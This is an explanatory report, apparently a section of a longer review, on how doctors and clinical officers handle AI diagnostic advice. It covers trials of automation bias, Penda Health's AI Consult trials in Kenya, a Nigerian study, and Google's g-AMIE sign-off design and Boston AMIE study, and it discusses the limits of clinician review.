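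The same paper describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of its label. Some of what looks like excessive trust in machines may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of resisting a wrong second opinion. However, one faulty version of a software program can give the same wrong opinion to every doctor who uses it.

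### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

In theory, a doctor who sees an AI's reasons for its answer can spot a bad reason and reject the answer. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023. Clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was causing each patient's illness. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the clinicians were right 73% of the time without help, and a standard AI model raised this to 75.9–77.4%.

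The researchers also showed clinicians predictions from a model they had deliberately biased. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and *AI Consilium* notes that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Two thirds of the participants had not known that an AI model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so many may not have known what to look for. Even so, the trial is evidence against treating the mere display of an explanation as a safeguard.

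Citations differ from other kinds of explanation because the doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied them with CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own. The researchers did not randomize the physicians to different conditions, but they recorded the first answers, so they could tell when a physician changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

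Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong. Both figures would be 100% if physicians could always tell good advice from bad.

The physicians' opinion of the citations made a large difference:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
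|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians rarely accepted wrong answers when the sources looked unconvincing, but when at least one source looked convincing, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions. As with DeepRare's references, a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without supporting the specific claim.

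The table doesn't prove that the citations caused the switches. A physician who was already unsure may have been more likely both to find a source convincing and to change the answer. The figures for wrong advice also rest on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair correct and incorrect answers with good citations, merely relevant ones, or none. The problem may be worse in practice, because a busy doctor can skip judging the sources, while physicians in the study had to judge every source before they could finalize an answer.

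### When does the pair beat the doctor or the AI?

The following calculation is invented. Suppose an AI tool is right in 90% of 1,000 cases and a doctor working alone is right in 75%. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated, and that the doctor changes an answer only to adopt the AI's. The cases then fall into four groups:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 675 | 75 |
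| Doctor wrong at first | 225 | 25 |

The doctor's use of the advice matters only in the 225 cases where the AI could correct the doctor and the 75 where it could mislead the doctor. If the doctor accepts a share *g* of the good advice in the 225 cases and a share *b* of the bad advice in the 75, the doctor and AI together are right in 750 + 225*g* − 75*b* cases.

The pair beats the doctor alone if 225*g* is greater than 75*b*, that is, if *b* is less than three times *g*. This condition is easy to meet, because a doctor who accepts 40% of the good advice does better with the AI than alone, even when accepting all the bad advice.

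Beating the AI alone is much harder. The pair must be right in more than 900 cases, so *b* must be less than 3*g* − 2. A doctor who accepts two thirds or less of the good advice can't do it, even by rejecting all the bad advice. A doctor who accepts 80% of the good advice must accept less than 40% of the bad.

| Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Pair right in 1,000 cases | Better than |
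|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 735 | Neither |
| 64% | 35% | 868 | The doctor only |
| 80% | 20% | 915 | Both |
| 100% | 100% | 900 | The doctor (equals the AI) |

The second row uses rates close to those in the CORA study and gives the same ordering, with the AI alone scoring higher than physicians using it. In the study, physicians reached 82.6% with CORA's help, while CORA's own answers were right in 87.5% of the same decisions, by a count from the published figures. However, the assumption that the AI's errors are unrelated to the physicians' is too generous. CORA was right in about 91% of decisions where the physician had started with the right answer, but only about 80% where the physician had started with a wrong one and most needed help.

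In the second row, the doctor wrongly rejects good advice in about 81 cases and wrongly accepts bad advice in about 26. The doctor therefore misses more correct diagnoses by ignoring the AI than by trusting it too much. This is consistent with the NOHARM study, in which physicians left out good recommendations. But a hospital may worry more about the 26 cases, because those patients would have received the right diagnosis without the tool.

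The balance depends on the tool's accuracy. If the tool is right only half the time, as it might be on an unfamiliar group of patients, it could correct the doctor in 125 cases and mislead the doctor in 375. If the doctor still accepts 64% of correct advice and 35% of incorrect advice, the doctor and tool together are right in about 699 cases, which is worse than the doctor alone. Accepting advice at rates that work well with an accurate tool can therefore make a doctor less accurate with a poor one, and the doctor may have no way of knowing that the tool's accuracy has changed.

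If the tool is right 98% of the time, a doctor using it easily outperforms a doctor working alone. But to outperform the tool alone, the doctor must accept about 94% of its correct advice, even when rejecting all of its incorrect advice. As tools improve, a doctor who checks every case is less likely to raise average accuracy above the tool's own.

### Would training or a better interface solve the problem?

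These trials can be read as showing that doctors can work well with AI if they have proper training or better software. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that the benefits may be greater with training in AI or a collaborative workflow.

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, AI-trained physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it, a far larger gain than Goh and colleagues found among untrained US physicians. The larger gain does not establish that training helps, because both groups in Pakistan had received it and the trial measured the effect of access to the model. The physicians without the model also scored much lower than their US counterparts, which left more room for improvement. To measure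 the effect of training, researchers would have to assign it at random.

The planted-error trial shows that incorrect AI advice can still mislead trained physicians. Training may have reduced this effect, but the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison. Trained physicians also failed to use some of the model's good advice, since the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it in the earlier trial.

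The case for better software is stronger. Everett and colleagues' system produced gains of 7 to 10 points, compared with 2 points for the ordinary chatbot in Goh and colleagues' trial, which used the same cases and scoring. But Everett's physicians were also more familiar with AI (39% used it at least weekly, compared with 16% of Goh's), so the two trials can't show how much of the improvement came from the software.

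*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, isolates the effect of an interface more directly. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light color for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

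This is good evidence that an interface can make doctors more selective. It is less clear how well the warnings would work on errors that language models make on their own. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. If all the models made the same error about a rare disease, the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis, which would give the doctor one more reason to believe it.

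### Can a doctor's review make an unreliable tool safe?

The other reading is that a hospital can't claim an AI tool is safe just because a doctor checks each case. Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, although the models can't reliably flag the uncertain ones. This review protects patients only if doctors catch most of the wrong advice. A higher average score doesn't show that they do, because the gain can come entirely from cases in which the AI was right.

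The trials support this reading on the narrower question of catching errors. When CORA was wrong, physicians using it gave up about a third of their correct answers, even though they had just examined its sources. Trained physicians did markedly worse when the advice they received contained errors. The problem also occurs outside written cases. Chen and colleagues cite a real deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical notes.

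Written cases may underestimate how well doctors handle AI advice, because the doctor and the AI receive the same text. In a clinic, the doctor can also see that a patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest, ask another question or wait a day. Written cases may also overestimate doctors, because errors are easier to anticipate when they occur in every second case than in every fiftieth. Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can make doctors less likely to notice the errors that remain.

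Better training and software could therefore raise doctors' average accuracy without making their review a sufficient safeguard. The nudge trial comes closest to a counterexample, but its warnings came from other AI models, so the doctors were not the only check. A hospital that relies on review should at least measure how often its doctors reject wrong advice and report this separately from overall accuracy, as Chanda and colleagues recommend. It also needs safeguards that work when doctors miss an error, such as regular audits of past cases and a way to withdraw a faulty version of the tool.

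## AI review of consultations in Kenyan clinics: the AI Consult trial

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has unusually full records of how clinicians use AI advice with real patients. Its tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' notes as they write and warns of possible mistakes. The clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and diagnose and prescribe on their own.

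*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of the tool. The tool improved the officers' notes but did not clearly improve their patients' health. Physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings for the study, which makes it possible to count how often officers rejected good advice and accepted bad advice.

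### How AI Consult checks a consultation

The officer fills in fields for the patient's complaint, the history and examination, any tests, the diagnosis and the prescriptions. Each time the officer finishes a field, the software sends everything entered so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model's instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of what deserves each level of warning. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action.

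| Color | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A check mark |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the officer can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concern | A pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the officer can leave the entry unchanged or edit it, which triggers a new check. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a red alert that led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

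MAI-DxO and DeepRare rank the diagnoses first, and a person then responds to the ranking. With AI Consult, the officer commits to a diagnosis and a plan before the model comments on them, so every diagnosis starts with a named person who answers for it. Penda also stores the notes as they stood at each check, the model's response and the final version. A reviewer can use these records to see whether the advice changed the officer's mind, which the dermatology study could not show.

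The model receives the officer's diagnosis before commenting on it, so a green check mark is not an independent second opinion. Everett and colleagues found the same problem with GPT-4. The officer's diagnosis isn't fully independent either, since the model's comments on the history may arrive before the officer writes the diagnosis.

The officer keeps full responsibility for the patient's care, although liability for overriding a correct alert is a separate legal question. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. During the trial, an independent safety board could recommend suspending it.

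### How Penda got officers to use it

The first version, introduced in February 2024, worked only on request. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes it as a single button with a choice of four prompts, one of which asked for a comprehensive review. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that officers used it in 46.8% of consultations from July to September 2024. In the sample the researchers examined, the advice led to no change in the notes 62% of the time.

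The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs its check automatically after each field, so the officer can correct a mistake before explaining the plan to the patient. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

Other changes were smaller. Early testers kept waiting for alerts that never came, so Penda added the green check mark. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert, but Penda relaxed the rule for gaps in the patient's history, because officers start to ignore alerts that appear too often. When many officers used the tool at once, its answers came too late to help, so engineers had to cut the average wait to under three seconds.

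Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was red. It also ran the tool silently for officers without access, recording the alerts they would have seen. In the first month, officers with access left only slightly fewer visits in red than those without it. After Penda brought in coaching and peer champions, and told each officer how their rate compared with their colleagues', the rate fell substantially.

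The "left in red" rate helps managers find alerts that officers miss or ignore, but it is a risky performance target for individual officers. Correctly rejecting a bad alert raises the rate, and an officer can lower it by rewording the notes until the alert is no longer red, without changing the patient's care. If officers were asked for a one-line reason whenever they left an alert in red, a reviewer could tell a considered rejection from an oversight.

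### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Korom and colleagues, a team from Penda and OpenAI, studied the second version in 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda randomly gave half the officers in each clinic access to it. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 of them, chosen at random, without knowing which officers had the tool.

Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer for every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, the reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. The benefit grew after the coaching began. Officers also seemed to learn from the alerts, as the share of visits with an initial red response fell from 45% to 35%.

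In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the calls. OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyze it and selected the reviewing physicians. The reviewers didn't know which group each consultation came from, which protects against favoritism, but they judged only what the officers had written down.

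### Treatment failure in the randomized trial

The later trial measured patient outcomes. From April 22 to July 16, 2025, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers, of whom 52 had AI Consult and 51 did not. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two family physicians judged each reported event without knowing the officer's group.

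Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favors the tool, whereas the raw percentages slightly favor care without it. Neither result is statistically significant.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

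The researchers randomized officers, and the two groups of patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often in some clinics for other reasons, such as sicker patients, the difference between the groups' raw failure percentages partly reflects differences between the clinics.

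In an invented example of the effect, treatment fails more often in clinic A than in clinic B, and most of the patients with the tool happen to go to clinic A.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

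The tool does better in each clinic but worse when the clinics are combined. Comparing patients within the same clinic gives an odds ratio of about 0.75, close to the trial's adjusted figure.

Something similar probably happened in the trial, but readers can't confirm it because the published breakdown by clinic gives patient numbers without failure rates. The adjustment for individual officers may also have mattered, since it limits the influence of one officer with many failures. The clinic-level estimates favored the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

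The adjusted result is the better estimate, but it is imprecise: about five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. A benefit that large now looks unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible.

The trial may also have underestimated the tool's benefit, because some officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult before and could have learned from its alerts. The trial began in the same network four days after the 2025 study ended, and the first version had been available for more than a year. The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice.

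### Better notes and uncertain safety

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 of the trial's consultations. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Some of this improvement may be limited to the notes, because officers could copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record.

AI Consult did not clearly improve the specific decisions that the trial tracked. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, the decision to give or withhold antibiotics was correct in 42% with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure were also similar in the two groups. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 that the model cost to run, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the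 tool. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths in the AI Consult trial to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms and does not establish that care with the tool is as safe as care without it. They cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, as saying that AI can be integrated safely into clinical work, which is a broader claim than the trial supports.

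### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also rated the advice in 1,000 red alerts and judged whether the officer's response was justified. The table combines the panel's ratings with counts from Agweyu and colleagues' published flow diagram.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
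| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| All alerts | 195 (19.5%) | 573 (57.3%) | 232 (23.2%) | 1,000 |
| Officer's response judged justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 (28.4%) |

The advice was at least mostly safe in 918 alerts (91.8%) and to some degree unsafe in 42 (4.2%). Officers rejected good advice outright 206 times. They accepted unsafe advice 25 times, nine times in full and 16 in part. They rejected good advice about eight times as often as they accepted unsafe advice, mainly because so little of the advice was unsafe.

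The officers rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the good advice, so they filtered it to some extent. But they followed about a fifth of each kind in full. The rates for unsafe advice are based on 42 alerts and could easily be off by 15 percentage points. If the tool gave bad advice more often, this amount of filtering would let much of it through.

The panel judged only 28.4% of responses justified, mainly because officers had not done enough of what the model recommended, rather than because they had followed bad advice. In 487 of the 716 unjustified responses, the officer followed the advice only partly, and in at least 446 of those the advice was good. The panel also approved only 18 of the 232 outright rejections.

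Some of those rejections may have been more sensible than they looked. An officer may know that the patient can't afford a test or has already had it elsewhere. If the officer doesn't write this down, a panel that depends on the record can't take it into account.

The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often the model gave a green check mark to a dangerous plan. To find out, a clinic would also have to review a sample of green consultations, which officers have no particular reason to look at again.

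### The 67 harmful recommendations in the final notes

Chen and colleagues cite a deployment in which 67 of 115 harmful recommendations reached the final notes. That deployment used the first version of AI Consult, which gave advice only on request. In Agweyu and colleagues' safety study, Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 and found a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of the model's responses (7.8%). They rated 37 as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. Officers appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had been harmed.

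The researchers calculate that officers acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Harmful advice counted as acted on if any of it appeared in the final notes, while beneficial advice counted only if it reduced a risk in the officer's first draft. Because of this difference, the percentages don't show that harmful advice was more persuasive.

A later check found that most of the 37 major concerns were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the officer's notes. In such cases, the mistake reached the final notes because the model failed to object to it. Ten of the 37 had been flagged by only one reviewer. The 67 cases are therefore good evidence that the tool and the officer together let errors through, but weaker evidence that the tool led officers to make them. Training officers to resist bad advice would not prevent errors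 that the model also makes.

Some of the model's mistakes came from a lack of local context. It interpreted "FGC", which the officers use for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. An experienced officer would probably spot both errors. The model also identified problems that officers had missed. For a 25-year-old woman diagnosed with only a runny nose, it pointed to blood results that suggested anemia, and the officer added this to the notes.

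Officers at least partly followed 60% of the unsafe red alerts in the later trial, compared with 58% in the safety study. The definitions differ too much for a strict comparison, but nothing here suggests that the new interface made officers better at rejecting bad advice. It seems to have helped more with good advice, since officers at least partly followed 78% of the good red alerts.

### Physicians who examined the same patients in Nigeria

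Both Penda studies found better care when physicians judged it from the notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians who had met the patient would agree. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients. They wrote a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan if they wished. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient. Later, the physician rated the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Because of an early software error, the researchers used these ratings for only 491 patients.

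The feedback changed the diagnosis in 41% of plans and the prescriptions in 54%. The health workers found it helpful, and academic physicians who read the notes later preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more urinary infection and anemia tests that did. They did not detect significantly more of these conditions.

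The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as toward it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that moved their plans closer to the physician's.

Missing information explains only part of this. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

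These results may not carry over to Penda. The Nigerian health workers knew that their plans would not affect the patient's treatment, and they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. The physicians' plans could also be wrong, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Still, the Nigerian study is a reason to doubt that better-rated notes mean better care, and the Kenyan trial's results for patients do not remove that doubt. Penda could test this directly by having a physician examine a small random sample of its patients before reading the officer's notes or the model's advice.

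## Physician sign-off before a diagnosis reaches the patient: guardrailed AMIE

At Penda, the officer writes a diagnosis and the AI comments on it. Google reversed this order in a version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), its research system for diagnostic conversations. The original AMIE, presented in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), gave medical advice directly to simulated patients in text chats. But individual diagnoses and treatment plans are regulated activities for which a licensed professional must be accountable. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues therefore built guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). g-AMIE questions the patient and drafts a diagnosis and a plan, but a physician must approve the draft before the patient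 sees it.

Physician sign-off allows mistakes to be corrected when it is easiest, before the patient has acted on the diagnosis. But the safety of the diagnosis then depends heavily on how well one physician reviews a draft.

### How g-AMIE takes a history without giving advice

Guardrailed AMIE uses three agents, all built on Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. The dialogue agent interviews the patient, starting with a general history. It then forms a provisional differential diagnosis and asks questions that help distinguish between the possibilities. At the end it summarizes what it has learned, asks the patient to correct or add to the summary, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

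The guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and has up to three attempts to remove any individual medical advice. Vedadi and colleagues define such advice as any diagnosis or recommended next step, such as a test or treatment, that is tailored to the patient. When one actor asked whether the symptoms could mean cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

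The boundary is often unclear. Three medical students who labeled 100 earlier AMIE conversations for such advice reached only 80% agreement. The guardrail agent's classifications matched the final labels about 96% of the time, but the researchers had based those labels on the two students who agreed with each other most.

After the conversation, the third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical note with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (here, a ranked differential with reasons) and plan. It writes the first two parts from the transcript, then uses those parts and the transcript to write the assessment and plan. Finally, it drafts a message to the patient in plain language.

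An omission early in the note can affect the diagnosis. In one case, g-AMIE missed pain in the upper right abdomen and then argued that cholecystitis, which typically causes such pain, was less likely. A physician who read only the note would have found the argument consistent with it.

### What the physician sees and can change

The physician works in a web page called the clinician cockpit, with the transcript on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and the message to the patient on the right. The physician can edit every part of the note and the drafted message, but not the transcript, and then either sends the message or tells the patient that a follow-up consultation is needed. Ten outpatient physicians helped design the page, and all of them wanted access to the full conversation.

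The cockpit offers no way to ask the patient another question, order a test or call an ambulance. Several physicians who used it asked for options like these in later interviews. As in the dermatology study, the physician reads the AI's differential without first recording their own.

### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested the design on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Half involved conditions that UK guidance expects physician assistants to handle on their own. Each actor played the same scenario three times in a text chat: once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician with about five years or less in practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE and write the same kind of note and message.

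Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the drafts in the cockpit. The researchers didn't tell them who had taken the history, and asked them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Another 19 physicians evaluated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
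| "Red flag" questions covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Final result rated poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

g-AMIE's differential included the correct diagnosis in 91.7% of scenarios. This figure could be biased in g-AMIE's favor because the program that scored the diagnoses was based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model behind g-AMIE. But the human evaluators also rated g-AMIE's differentials above those of both groups of clinicians.

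The comparison is weak evidence of how good the clinicians are in ordinary practice. Nobody had trained them to take a history by text while withholding their conclusions, and medical schools teach physicians to link their questions to possible diagnoses. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, warn that the study probably underestimates clinicians considerably.

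The guardrail figures depend on a single rating per consultation. Raters found definite advice in none of g-AMIE's consultations, 15% of the physicians' and 5% of the other clinicians'. In one borderline case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. That suggestion was harmless, but any advice the guardrail misses reaches the patient before a physician has read the conversation.

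### Edits that rarely improved the differential

The reviewing physicians edited often. They saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they reviewed across all three groups, and 50% of g-AMIE's plans.

The evaluators compared the drafts with the edited versions. Edits improved g-AMIE's differential in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. They improved the physicians' differentials in 12 scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10.

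This may be partly because a good draft leaves less room for improvement. Many edits also had other aims, such as shortening g-AMIE's long notes or adding a warning about when to seek urgent care. The researchers' own reading of the notes found that reviewers consistently corrected details g-AMIE had made up. None of these edits would raise the score for the differential. Unlike the reviewers, the evaluators knew the correct diagnosis, so a reasonable change could still count against a reviewer.

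Even so, the evaluators judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in only 50.0% of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7%, they thought there was too little information to send one. A hospital that tracked only approvals would see a 93.3% approval rate and miss these problems.

### What the 40% time saving leaves out

Physicians took about 40% less time to review a g-AMIE case than physicians in Tu and colleagues' study took to conduct a whole text consultation. Different physicians took part in the two studies, and typing to a patient is slow, so the saving over an ordinary visit could be smaller. The figure also excludes any follow-up consultation the reviewer requests.

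Seven of the reviewers, interviewed afterwards, described editing as mentally demanding. They were trying to write for the patient, other clinicians and billing at the same time. g-AMIE's notes were also longer than the clinicians' and took slightly more time to review.

### AMIE with 100 patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with real patients. This version had no sign-off step. Instead, a physician watched every conversation live, and at the end of each chat AMIE told the patient about possible diagnoses to discuss with a doctor.

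From April to November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit. A supervising physician followed each chat by screen sharing and had to stop it if someone was in danger, if the chat seriously distressed the patient or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. The clinic then sent the patient's doctor a summary and the transcript, which included the possible diagnoses. The study had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE.

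The supervisors didn't stop any of the 100 conversations, which is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. They commented in three: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and the patients knew that a physician was watching.

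Eight weeks after the visits, three internists reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. Without seeing AMIE's output, they settled on a final diagnosis for each patient. If very close matches count as correct, AMIE had ranked this diagnosis first in 56% of cases and among the first three in 75%. The diagnosis appeared in the list, within the first seven entries, in 90% of cases.

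This agreement may be partly circular because the doctors could read AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis, and no test confirmed that diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. In the 46 cases confirmed by a test, AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower but still high.

Physicians who compared the differential diagnoses without knowing their source found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's and the doctors', but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of examining the patient, and could also use the medical record and AMIE's transcript.

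Live supervision required a physician's full attention throughout each chat, so it saved no physician time. It suits a first study with real patients, but a clinic could hardly sustain it routinely. AMIE is still a research system. In its report on a June 2026 paper about AMIE and disease management, Nature Asia says the researchers want more work done before anyone uses AMIE in clinical care.

### The case against the "clinician in the loop"

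Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the tool's output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing extra documentation, justifying the decision to the patient and, if the tool is right, facing liability for a delayed diagnosis. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight moves responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention.

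Abulibdeh and colleagues write in the *Lancet* that such oversight "often collapses into superficial reviews and cursory approvals" (quoted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop*, 2026). In a brief, the US health research agency AHRQ warns, as Wu and colleagues do, that reliable systems can make reviewers less vigilant.

The Boston study supports the complaint about time. In 16 of 60 surveys, the patient's doctor reported having no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. If a doctor had been required to sign off on those patients' diagnoses, the patients would have had to wait, or the doctor would have approved a diagnosis without reading the conversation behind it.

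A second complaint is that reviewers see only what the system's questions bring out. In one simulated consultation, a woman with a probable stomach ulcer had vomited something that looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. g-AMIE asked about her pain, meals and medication, but not about this. She mentioned it only because g-AMIE asked at the end whether it had missed anything. Otherwise the reviewer would not have seen it in the transcript or the note. In Boston, every patient was due to see a doctor afterwards, who could ask further questions, but a patient who receives only an approved message doesn't have that chance.

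Critics also object that the doctor takes the blame for a system they don't control. In g-AMIE's design, the reviewing physician remains accountable for the decision, but other people chose the model, its questions, the length of its notes and the two options on the screen. The physician can reject individual drafts but can't fix the cause of recurring bad ones.

### Would audits, selective review or shared responsibility help?

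A second physician could audit a sample of approved cases. The evaluators in the g-AMIE study did roughly this, and they found many badly edited messages despite a high approval rate. But they had the correct diagnosis for every scenario, which an auditor in a clinic would often lack. An audit also finds mistakes only after the messages have been sent.

An audit needs a large sample to catch rare errors. If 1% of approved messages contain a dangerous mistake, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of including none of them. The clinic would have to audit about 300 messages to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

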